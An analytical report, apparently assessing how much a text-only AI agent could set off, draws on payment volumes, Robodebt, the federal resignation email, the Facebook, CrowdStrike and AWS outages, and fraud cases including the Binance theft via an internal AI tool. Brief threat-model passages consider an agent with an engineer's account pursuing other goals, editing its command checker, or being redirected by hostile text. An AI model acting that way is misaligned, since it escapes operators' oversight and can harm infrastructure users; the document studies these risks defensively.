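| Act | Volume | Does text alone suffice? | Remaining step |
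|---|---|---|---|
| Large US bank transfer | 210 million (2024) | Yes | Often a second approver |
| ACH payment | 35.2 billion (2025) | Yes | For debits, the payer's earlier permission |
| Electronic US tax return or form | 224 million (fiscal 2025) | Yes | Identity check, usually by PIN |
| US bankruptcy petition | 517,000 (2024) | Yes, to stop creditors | Questioning under oath, to clear debts |
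| UK company registration | 891,000 (year to March 2024) | Not since November 2025 | Identity check on new directors |
| Sale of an existing US home | 4.1 million (2024) | No | Notary |
| US eviction | 3.6 million cases filed (typical year before 2020) | No | Force, if the tenant stays |
| Federal workplace safety inspection | 34,000 (fiscal 2023) | No | Physical presence |
| Becoming a US citizen | 818,500 (fiscal 2024) | No | Interview and an oath, normally in person |
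| US arrest | 10.1 million (2019) | No | Force |

The combined volumes suggest that text suffices for more than 99.9% of these acts, almost entirely because ACH payments make up nearly 99% of the total. This total counts a monthly gym fee the same as an arrest. Without ACH the figure is about 96%, and a different choice of ten acts would change it again. The table's last column is more useful. It shows that writing alone tends to suffice for moving money and changing a record, while the state usually requires someone to be physically present when it grants citizenship, enters a workplace or locks a person up.

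Even when an action requires physically seizing someone, text often determines who is seized. In 2004, police in Coffee County, Alabama, asked whether Bennie Herring had any outstanding warrants, and a clerk in the neighbouring county found one in the database. Officers arrested Herring and found drugs and a gun. The clerk then discovered that the court had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier and that nobody had updated the database. The correction came within about 15 minutes of the original request, but officers had already arrested and searched him. In 2009 the Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence. The table would list an agent that could only edit the warrant database as unable to arrest anyone, even though its edits could lead to arrests.

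### Who is bound when software signs

Much of this writing has legal effect only because legislators decided to treat electronic text as legally valid. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, nobody can deny a contract or signature legal effect solely because it is electronic. A signature can be any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign. Congress excluded some documents, including wills, divorce papers, court orders, and notices of a water shutoff or eviction from a home, most of which can do great harm to people who fail to read them.

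The Act also covers "electronic agents", meaning programs or other automated means that start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it at the time. Nobody can reject a contract merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, goes further by allowing two programs to form a contract even if no individual knew about it or looked at the terms.

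The drafters had simple ordering systems in mind, but they wrote in their official comments that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, not just automatically, and that courts could then interpret the definition to cover such programs. A language agent that orders pumps already seems to be covered.

The drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool, so the contract binds whoever used it. Unlike a broker, it is not an agent in the ordinary legal sense and has no duties of its own. After a chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and made the airline pay. The claim was for misleading a customer and did not concern a contract, but the reasoning applies easily to contracts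 too.

Mistakes involving automated systems are harder to resolve. On 19 April 2017 a fault cut off Quoine, a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, from outside prices. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to quote a fallback price of ten bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the going rate, if market data ran out. The exchange's software bought at that price on behalf of other customers. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. In 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled for B2C2. Quoine's terms said that completed trades were irreversible. To decide whether B2C2 had exploited a mistake, the majority considered what its programmer had known when writing the software.

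That test suits a program whose author chose the price, but it suits a language agent badly because the developer will not have considered the deal and the company that deployed the agent may not know it happened. The company will probably still be bound in most cases, if only because somebody has to bear the loss and it chose to use the software. Attribution is most doubtful when an outsider has tricked the agent with hostile text, since the company can argue that the resulting order was never its act.

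### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a government agency can pursue debts by letter without legal authority. From 2016 the welfare agency used software to compare the income benefit recipients had reported with the annual income in their tax records. Where the two differed, the agency asked the recipient to explain. If the person did not supply payslips or bank statements, the software calculated a debt as if the annual income had been earned evenly over the year.

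Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and then claims benefits for thirteen fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her tax records show A$26,000 for the year. The software averages this over 26 fortnights and records A$1,000 of unreported income for each fortnight she was on benefits. Benefit entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so the average could not show whether she owed money.

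Officials had examined about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, and the automated system could start that many cases in a week. The first letters omitted the telephone number of the team that handled these cases. Some people never received a letter because it went to an old address. Their failure to reply still counted against them, and the government could recover the money by reducing their benefits, taking their tax refunds or sending in debt collectors.

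The government had reason to know that this was unlawful. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 stated that no change in the law was necessary. A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against the method several times in 2017. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not easily cite his rulings. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato.

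By then the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the judge who approved a later settlement. It had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, so 88% of the people who received an unlawful demand paid at least part of it. This is Barnard's zone of indifference on a national scale, although many had little choice once the deductions began.

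A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts. The Commission estimated that the scheme brought in A$406 million and cost A$971 million. The government refunded what it had collected, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

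The software used no artificial intelligence, and a competent clerk could have done the arithmetic by hand. But automating the work removed the clerk, who might have noticed that the sums made no sense. Courts and tribunals corrected the error, but the main correction came more than three years after the letters began. That delay is the important number for the last step of the estimate.

### The resignation email

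On 28 January 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management, which handles government personnel policy, emailed roughly two million federal civilian employees under the subject line "Fork in the Road". They could resign by replying "Resign" from their government account, and would then be paid until the end of September, mostly without having to work. The office warned those who stayed that it could not guarantee their jobs. It had only just built a system for emailing the whole workforce from one address, and some employees had mistaken its test messages for phishing.

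Unions sued, and George O'Toole, a federal judge in Boston, suspended the deadline on 6 February but lifted the suspension six days later. He held that the unions were not directly affected by the offer and that such complaints should go to the government's labour relations bodies. He did not decide whether the offer was lawful. The office closed the programme that evening and said that about 75,000 people had accepted, a little over 3% of the workforce. The White House had hoped for 5% to 10%.

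After an employee sent the one-word reply, the agency still had to confirm that the person was eligible, and many agencies then sent a longer agreement to sign. Some agencies exempted whole occupations. The IRS told staff it needed for the tax season that they could not leave until mid-May. Agencies later reopened the offer themselves, and by the summer about 154,000 employees had taken it across all rounds.

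Australians who ignored the letter acquired a debt, while Americans who ignored the email kept their jobs, at least initially. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 88% and 3%, although the comparison is loose because a debt and a resignation are very different things. Someone who can set the default has more power than someone who can only make an offer, even if both send the same number of messages.

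On 22 February the personnel office used the same address to ask every employee for five things they had accomplished that week. Elon Musk, who was leading the administration's cost-cutting, announced on social media that failing to reply would count as resigning. Silence would then have had an official effect, as it had in Australia. The leaders of the FBI, the State Department and the Defense Department told their staff not to reply for now, and two days later the personnel office told agencies that replying was voluntary.

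## Operating records: what written commands control in infrastructure

FBI employees could leave an email from the personnel office unanswered because their leaders told them to, but a router runs any valid command from an account with the right permissions. The engineers who operate power grids, air traffic systems, telecom networks and data centres therefore use some of the most powerful text interfaces. They also depend on speech and manual work, much more in some industries than in others.

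### How operators give instructions

Grid operators have to balance supply and demand from second to second. Control software does much of the fine adjustment by sending signals to power stations every few seconds. Operators can also open or close many large circuit breakers, the switches that connect a line to the rest of the grid, by clicking on a screen. But a lot of equipment, especially on local networks, has no remote control, so someone has to drive there and operate it by hand.

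Air traffic controllers follow aircraft on a screen and tell pilots by radio what height, heading and speed to fly. Written flight plans support these conversations. Airlines file them in a standard format, and computers pass each plan from one control centre to the next ahead of the aircraft.

Telephone and internet companies run networks of routers, the machines that direct data towards its destination. Each router follows a configuration, a list of its connections and rules. Engineers change it by typing commands or having software send the same change to many routers at once. Routers also exchange messages about which addresses they can reach, and no person reads these.

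Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have gone furthest in controlling infrastructure through written commands. A customer can order a server with a short written request that software fulfils within minutes. Configuration files and address records determine which machines do which work, and software writes many of them.

| System | Typed commands and files | Messages between machines | Speech | Manual work |
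|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | Opening a breaker from the control room | Output signals to power stations | Switching orders to field crews | Working switches that have no motor |
| Air traffic | Flight plans, some clearances | Radar data | Most urgent instructions | Flying the aircraft, repairing radar |
| Telecom network | Router configurations | Lists of reachable addresses | Calls between engineers during a fault | Laying cable, replacing equipment |
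| Cloud service | Configuration files, requests for servers | Address updates, health checks | Calls during an outage | Replacing servers, maintaining power and cooling |

### Repeating an order back

The power dispatchers in the Department of Labor's survey all use the telephone every day, and the industry's rules help explain why. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the grid. Under NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, someone who receives a spoken instruction from another person must repeat it, though not necessarily word for word, or ask to hear it again. The person who gave the instruction must then confirm that the repetition is correct, or reissue the instruction if it is not.

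If an operator orders a crew by telephone to open breaker 12 and the crew repeats "breaker 20", the operator can correct them before anyone touches a switch. SnoPUD's *Communications*, part of the utility's switching manual, adds that the operator must speak directly to the employee in charge of working the switch and both must identify themselves.

NERC requires less confirmation for written orders than for spoken ones. If an operator sends one instruction to several people at once, spoken or written, the operator only has to verify that at least one of them received it. For a written instruction to a single person, the standard does not require the recipient to repeat it. That makes sense if the danger is mishearing, since the recipient can reread a written order. Repeating an order back does little to guard against an order from the wrong person, because it confirms what the order was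 but not whether the caller had the right to give it.

The standard also requires operators to be trained before they issue any such instruction, and staff to be assessed every year on whether they follow the protocol. *Communications Reliability Standards*, the 2015 order in which the US energy regulator FERC approved the standard, presents these measures as improvements in reliability. They hinder a text-only agent mainly where the crew expects a telephone call. An agent with a voice could repeat an order perfectly, so the crew would have to rely on knowing who was calling.

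### Typed messages in the cockpit

Pilots and air traffic controllers are replacing some of their speech with text. With controller–pilot data link, a controller chooses a message from a standard list, fills in a height or a route, and sends it to a screen in the cockpit. The pilot presses a button to accept, refuse or ask for more time. Crews have used these messages over the oceans since the 1990s because long-distance voice radio is poor.

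The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had installed the system for departure clearances at 55 airports by the end of 2016 and at 62 by 2018. In 2019 the agency began extending the system to aircraft at cruising altitude. Since February 2020 the European Union has required most airliners that fly above 28,500 feet to carry the equipment. These milestones track equipment rather than messages, so they don't show what share of instructions pilots now receive in writing. Controllers still use the radio for anything urgent, since a pilot may take a while to answer a typed message.

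A typed clearance has no effect until a pilot accepts it, and pilots can refuse one that looks unsafe. In some aircraft, the pilot can load a new route into the flight computer without retyping it. This prevents typing errors, but the pilot then has to catch any mistake in the route by reading it.

Controllers and pilots depend on data that neither group writes. At about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November 2026, faults spread through the network that connects American air traffic control centres, and the government stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the faults reached 17 of the 22 centres that handle aircraft en route. The FAA said that roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overwhelmed ageing equipment. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA cautioned that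 the stop did not directly cause every cancellation.

It isn't clear that anyone's text was to blame. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, said two types of router were incompatible. The router's manufacturer said its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer", which would make the configuration the problem. The previous nationwide stop, in January 2023, is a better example. It followed the failure of the system that sends written notices to pilots, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). The FAA found that contractors had accidentally deleted files.

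### A command that disconnected Facebook

During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, someone issued a command that disconnected Facebook's entire backbone, the private network between its data centres. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the command was meant to assess how much capacity was available, and that a bug had kept a command-checking program from stopping it. Facebook has not published the command, and a spokesperson declined to add anything when Communications of the ACM asked about the checking program.

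Then an automatic safeguard made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. Engineers had programmed these servers to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, because a lost connection normally means something is wrong at the site. This time every site lost contact at once, so all the servers withdrew, and phones and computers could no longer look up Facebook's address.

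The outage lasted about six hours. *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) repeats a Reuters figure of 3.5 billion users across the company's apps, though many of them will not have tried to log in that afternoon. The engineers had lost their normal remote access, backup access and many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security procedures delayed their entry and the equipment was hard to modify even once they reached it.

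They also couldn't turn everything back on at once, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems. Staff had practised for large failures, so they restored the load gradually without causing further crashes. This was ordinary data-centre work, but an agent that could only type could not have done the most important part of it.

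### A form with one answer missing

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. Its engineers regularly send customers' computers new patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for, which they write by filling in the fields of a template. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one template had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

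This did no harm for months because earlier patterns had a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so the software never read the missing value. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a pattern that required that value. The software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list, and crashed Windows. The program that checks patterns before release had approved this one because it was also written as if there would be 21 values.

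CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to the times in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices crashed, an average of over 100,000 for each minute the file was available. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of those that had crashed kept crashing on restart before they could download the correction. Staff had to start these machines in recovery mode and delete the file, often in person and one machine at a time. If a disk was encrypted, they first needed its recovery key. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that many systems were back within hours and that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were online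 by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete after ten days.

CrowdStrike emphasises that the file contained configuration data, not code. The company released new versions of its software in stages, beginning with its own computers, and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it sent pattern updates to everyone at once. A change that looked minor therefore went through fewer checks and immediately reached many more computers than a change to the program itself.

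### An empty address at Amazon

Software wrote the text that caused the largest disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the disruption to a DNS record for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. One program plans which machines the record should list, and three copies of another program apply those plans.

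On the night of 19 October, one copy was running unusually late. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it wrote that plan into the record, another copy installed a much newer one, which the late copy then overwrote. The other copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address from the record. The database was still there, but programs that looked up its address found nothing.

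AWS engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. By then a system that manages physical servers had lost track of many of them, and it could not work through the backlog. The engineers had no established procedure for this, so they tried several remedies before limiting new requests and restarting parts of the system. Most services were back to normal about fourteen and a half hours after the outage began, but some customers' databases took until the following night to recover.

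AWS does not say how many people were affected. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Snapchat and the payment app Venmo among the services that went down. Customers' servers that were already running stayed up, which limited the damage. AWS describes no physical repairs, and operators appear to have carried out the whole recovery through software.

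| Outage | Faulty text | Reach | Time until staff reversed it | Main recovery | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | A maintenance command | 3.5 billion users | About 6 hours | About 6 hours | Engineers entered data centres |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A pattern in a configuration file | Over 8 million devices | 78 minutes | Up to ten days | Staff repaired many machines by hand |
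| AWS, 2025 | An empty address record | No total published | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14.5 hours | None described |

The law limits what a sender can take back in payments, whereas engineers may cancel their own commands at any time. But a command can cut the connection they need to cancel it, or cause damage that remains after they do. The last step of the estimate should therefore measure how long the effects last, not how quickly someone can withdraw the text.

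These three outages each began with an identifiable piece of text, so they are not a random sample of failures. Two outages in 2026 were similar. In February, a clean-up program at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies, treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' addresses, and the disruption lasted six hours (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). In July, Microsoft's cloud had a five-hour disruption after someone or something accidentally removed routes from network equipment (Cooter, 2026, *Microsoft's Californian outage*).

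The largest outage of 2026 fits this pattern less well. On 12 November, Microsoft's email service failed for 450 million users (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). By Microsoft's count, the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes (cited in Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a hidden software defect that appeared only when maintenance, redirected traffic and peak demand coincided, so no single command would have been enough to cause it. Data centres can also fail for physical reasons, such as the drone strikes on AWS sites in the Gulf and the underground cable fault in London that Haranas describes.

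### Safeguards that do not read messages

Some protective equipment works without instructions from the control room. A relay at a substation can disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and a spring-loaded valve on a boiler opens when the pressure gets too high. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that warn pilots directly, even when the air traffic controller's computer is down. The water company in the opening example could limit its disinfectant dose by installing a pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount. A written command could still interrupt treatment but couldn't poison the town with that chemical.

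Chemical plants often have separate computers, called safety controllers, that are used only to shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. They protect the plant only if they really are separate. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down and nobody was hurt, but the owners could no longer assume that the controllers were out of intruders' reach.

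Equipment operated by hand is harder to affect through a network. Before crews repair a power line, they may open a switch, padlock it and connect the line to the ground. Nobody in the control room can undo this by typing. A false message could still persuade the crew to remove the lock, which is one reason the utility wants its operator to speak directly to the person at the switch.

Staged releases limit how far a mistake can spread. An operator sends a change to a few machines, watches for trouble and then extends it to more. If CrowdStrike had tried its pattern on 1% of the eight million devices, about 80,000 would have crashed before anyone could stop it, which would still be serious but much easier to repair. The company has since introduced stages for pattern updates and given customers more control over when they arrive. AWS turned off the faulty address automation worldwide until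 it could fix the fault, and planned a limit on how much capacity one of its traffic systems can remove at a time.

Security teams have a reason to hurry, however, because AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities in recent months, and each needs a fix before an intruder finds it. Deutscher reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked November's outages to companies patching on a much larger scale. That explanation is plausible for some of the outages, though Microsoft's account of its own includes several other conditions. If operators shorten the stages to release fixes faster, they will also have less time to notice a bad one.

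Crews who can work without the control software shorten an outage. In December 2015 intruders cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine and disabled parts of the operators' systems. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. After a complete blackout, grid operators need power stations that can start without outside power, and people who know the order in which to reconnect the grid. A company that has dismissed those people or let their skills lapse will depend much more on its software than is apparent from its wiring diagram.

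Air traffic control has a simpler fallback, which is to keep aircraft on the ground. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes November's stop as a precaution. The stop was very expensive, but it replaced a possible danger in the air with queues at airports. Many infrastructure failures take this form because designers have chosen a safe state and made the system return to it. An electricity grid has no such safe state, because switching off the power endangers people who depend on it.

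### Why an engineer's mistake is not a stranger's opportunity

The Facebook engineer already had an account on the backbone's control system, and CrowdStrike's staff already had access to the system that distributes patterns. Their accidents show that text made an action effective, that the action needed no physical step, and that the checks failed to stop it. They don't show whether an agent has the necessary account, which is the estimate's third step, because the people and programs involved already had accounts.

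Facebook's recovery provides some evidence that outsiders face a high barrier. The company's precautions against unauthorised access slowed even its own engineers, who had permission, knew the equipment and could prove who they were. Facebook considered the delay acceptable in exchange for better security on ordinary days. AI agents have entered outside companies' systems during tests, so the barrier isn't absolute, but getting into one system does not give an agent control of a backbone network.

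Accidents are also poor evidence of how often checks fail. An outage becomes public when a dangerous command gets through, but operators rarely publish how many such commands their checks stopped. Facebook's program may have blocked thousands of bad commands before it missed one. Without that number, we cannot turn the outage into a probability for the last row of the estimate.

If a company gives an agent an engineer's account, the agent has the engineer's access, whether it makes an honest mistake or pursues some other goal, and only the remaining checks limit what happens. Someone who intended harm might cause more damage than these accidents did, because the engineer at Facebook wanted to measure capacity and stopped to repair the network as soon as it failed. An operator can reduce that risk by letting the agent read measurements and draft commands while a separate person or system decides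 whether to run them. The operator would also have to prevent the agent from editing the program that checks commands.

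## Fraud records: what a message can set off without authority

Fraud is the best evidence of what text can set off without authority, because fraudsters usually start with no right to act, whereas an engineer who breaks a network by accident already has an account on it. Fraud also tests an institution's checks against people trying to get past them, which accidents don't.

### Business email compromise

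The pump purchase would be an easy target. Suppose a thief breaks into the supplier's email account, reads the correspondence and waits until an invoice is due. The thief then writes from that account to say that the supplier has changed banks. The clerk at the water company enters the new account number and the treasury pays. The three-way match doesn't catch the fraud because the pumps arrived and the price is right, and the bank doesn't catch it because the company's real treasurer sent the order.

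In business email compromise, criminals can imitate an address by changing one letter, or pose as the victim's chief executive and demand an urgent transfer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* defines the crime to include hijacked phone numbers and video meetings, so the category is not purely textual.

The FBI's complaint centre received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 each. Only investment fraud caused larger total losses. Of the business email compromise complaints, 135 mentioned AI, and they accounted for $30.3 million, or 1% of the losses. These AI figures are a minimum, because the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only if it refers to AI, and a clerk who receives a fluent email cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

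In the FBI's chart of payment methods, one method accounts for 86% of business email compromise. It is almost certainly bank transfer, a category that combines wires and ACH. The National CIO Review's *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025* also interprets the charts as showing a central role for wire transfers. The 86% measures how often complainants reported the method, not how much money was sent by it, and does not separate urgent wires from cheap batch payments.

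When a victim reports a transfer quickly, the FBI can sometimes stop the money by asking the receiving bank to freeze the account, and it follows the money to a second bank if necessary. It did this for 3,900 incidents in 2025. Criminals had tried to take $1.16 billion in those incidents, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%, though freezing money doesn't by itself return it to the victim. The incidents also include other kinds of fraud, and the FBI never started the process for most complaints. Even if all $679 million had come from business email compromise, it would equal only 22% of that year's losses from that fraud.

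It matters who asks for the freeze. In August 2025 a group of home buyers sent $449,000 to a thief who had impersonated their attorneys by email. The real attorneys tried to contact the receiving bank, without success. After the FBI made its request, the bank replied that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

### Five frauds compared

| Case | Amount sought | Amount that got through | What stopped or recovered the rest |
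|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | $951 million | $101 million | A sanctions filter; a spelling mistake later saved $20 million |
| Google and Facebook, 2013–2015 | About $122 million | About $122 million | Nothing at the time, but both companies recovered money later |
| Forged police requests, 2021 | Customer data | Addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses | Some companies refused |
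| Graceland, 2024 | $2.85 million | Nothing | The owner sued and a judge stopped the sale |
| Binance, 2026 | Unknown | $6.3 billion | Other firms froze about $2.85 billion afterwards |

In February 2016 intruders inside the network of Bangladesh's central bank used its Swift credentials to order 35 payments from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed rejected all 35 because they lacked some routing details, so the thieves corrected them and sent them again, and five went through. The Fed held the other 30, worth about $850 million, largely by luck, because the receiving branch was on Jupiter Street in Metro Manila and "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping company under American sanctions. A bank along the route queried one of the five because the thieves had misspelled "foundation", and that $20 million came back. The remaining $81 million went to accounts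 in the Philippines, and most of it disappeared through casinos. A casino operator returned about $15 million.

Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, defrauded Google and Facebook by email, without needing access to anyone's bank. He registered a company in Latvia with the same name as Quanta, a Taiwanese manufacturer that sold equipment to both. He and his accomplices then emailed the two companies, asking them to pay what they owed Quanta into his company's accounts. Facebook sent about $99 million and Google about $23 million. When banks asked about such large transfers, he showed them forged contracts and letters. The debts were genuine, so checking whether the goods had arrived would not have exposed him. He later received a five-year prison sentence.

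Forged police requests can obtain customer data. American law lets a technology company give police a customer's data without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone's life is in danger. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given data to hackers posing as police in 2021. Such hackers often write from hacked police email accounts. The FBI later described a forged request that PayPal refused. Meta received about 21,700 emergency requests in the first half of 2021, nearly all presumably genuine, and supplied some data in response to 77%. Someone may die while a company verifies a request, so an employee has good reason to answer first and check afterwards.

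The Graceland fraud relied on false filings. Lisa Findley, of Missouri, invented a lender and claimed it had lent Elvis Presley's late daughter $3.8 million against the family's Memphis mansion. According to prosecutors, she filed a false claim with a Los Angeles court and a forged deed with the county register, then advertised a foreclosure auction in a newspaper. She offered to settle for $2.85 million. Presley's granddaughter sued, and the notary whose name was on the papers said she had never met Presley's daughter. A judge halted the auction the day before it was due.

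Fraud can do much more damage when the owner isn't watching. In 2021 Mike Hall, a clergyman working away from home, returned to his house in Luton, England, and found a builder inside. Someone had impersonated him and sold the house for £131,000.

### The Binance theft and its AI tool

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the cryptocurrency exchange's incident report on the attack, which took five months. In June, an engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers knew what he worked on and with whom. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a job, claiming to represent a company that did not exist. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief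 executive, they asked him to download a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October the attackers used the compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs withdrawals. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes and then moved on to others. In its *Security Incident Update*, Binance said it had found no evidence that the private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers, had leaked. The attackers could get the signing service to use the keys without stealing them.

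Nobody can cancel a completed cryptocurrency transfer, but exchanges and the issuers of some tokens can refuse to move stolen coins. By 3 November they had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what the thieves took. Recovering the money is slower. On 23 November, the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced steps to forfeit $1.1 billion. On 2 December, The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described the return of $28 million, less than half a percent of the stolen total, as the first major recovery. Binance had meanwhile replaced the stolen assets, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies involvement.

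People disagree about how much AI contributed to the hack. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was "making hacking so much easier now" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026)). The headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (2026) blames "vibe coding", the practice of letting AI write software with little supervision. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, rejects the idea that the attackers depended on AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says that none of the poisoned software, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials or the overly broad permission required a model. He thinks the only novelty was that the attackers used the victim's own AI.

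Segal's account fits the published sequence best. The AI tool appears in one step, and the attackers completed the attack with stolen credentials and a script. That step still mattered because it got them from one engineer's computer to the two developers' systems, though they might have found another route. Segal's company sells a product that monitors video calls for suspicious activity, so he has some interest in publicizing fake interviews, but his argument about AI doesn't depend on that.

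For a company that deploys agents, what the internal tool was allowed to do matters more than whether the thieves had a clever model. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer, wrote for the Korean news site iNews24 the day before Binance published its report. He thought the attackers had likely used AI but stressed that this was unconfirmed. He recommends separating an AI tool's permission to read from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. A thief who hijacks a tool that can only read and draft would still need someone else's account to change or send anything.

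### Why losses are small beside the payments

Americans' reported losses to business email compromise equal about three cents for every $1,000 that moves over ACH in a year. Including Fedwire transfers in the total lowers the ratio by more than 90%. Losses may be this low because institutions check well, but fraud may also be rare because it takes skilled people a long time, in which case AI could make it much more common.

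The ratio cannot settle this, because nearly all those payments are wages, bills and transfers that no criminal tried to touch. It would be more useful to compare successful frauds with attempts, but nobody knows how many attempts there are. Suppose criminals succeed 25,000 times a year. They might be making 2.5 million attempts and failing 99% of the time, or 50,000 attempts and failing half the time. In both cases, ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many losses unless institutions reacted, so even good checks don't stop losses from growing with the number of attempts. Better-written attempts would make more difference in the first case, because a 1% success rate has much more room to rise than a 50% one.

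Binance offers some evidence that checks catch a lot. The OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) records that the exchange's AI systems had blocked $10.53 billion in risky funds and 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in a little over a year. But a blocked transfer is not necessarily a prevented theft, and these systems were protecting customers from scams, whereas the thieves gained access through staff.

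The individual cases are less reassuring. The New York Fed stopped 89% of the money in the Bangladesh orders, but it did so because of a street name. Google and Facebook, which employ some of the world's best security engineers, followed false payment instructions for about two years. Famous cases are a biased sample, since a fraud that a clerk stops quickly rarely makes the news, but they show that large institutions can fail to stop a patient attacker.

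The cases also took a lot of work. The intruders were in Bangladesh Bank's network for about a year before they sent any orders, and Rimasauskas had to set up a company, open bank accounts and forge contracts. Even cruder frauds take labour. According to the FBI, criminal groups in Southeast Asia force trafficked people to run cryptocurrency investment scams. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to such scams in 2025. The FBI also says scammers can now use AI to generate thousands of different conversations quickly. Experiments with phishing emails also suggest that AI can do much of the research and writing.

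Capable models became widely available in 2023. Between then and 2025, losses from investment fraud rose by 89%, but losses from business email compromise rose by only 3%, less than inflation, although complaints rose by 15%. If labour were the only limit on business email compromise, those losses should have risen sharply too. Either criminals had not yet made much use of AI against companies, or something else was holding them back.

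A few very large thefts dominate total losses from cryptocurrency theft, so low losses in one half-year are weak evidence that the risk is low. The analytics firm TRM Labs counted a record 207 attacks in the first half of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Losses were $972 million, down from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, but one theft, from the exchange Bybit, made up about $1.5 billion of the 2025 figure. Without it, losses rose slightly. The Binance theft then took more than six times as much as all 207 attacks together.

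Criminals also need somewhere to send the money. In March 2025 a thief posing as a title company persuaded a pensioner in Missouri to wire over $1.3 million to an American account. The account's owner was the victim of another scam, in which somebody had told them to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. Recruiting people like this takes persuasion, so AI could ease a shortage of them too. It is harder for a text-only agent to open accounts under false names at banks that check a face or a passport.

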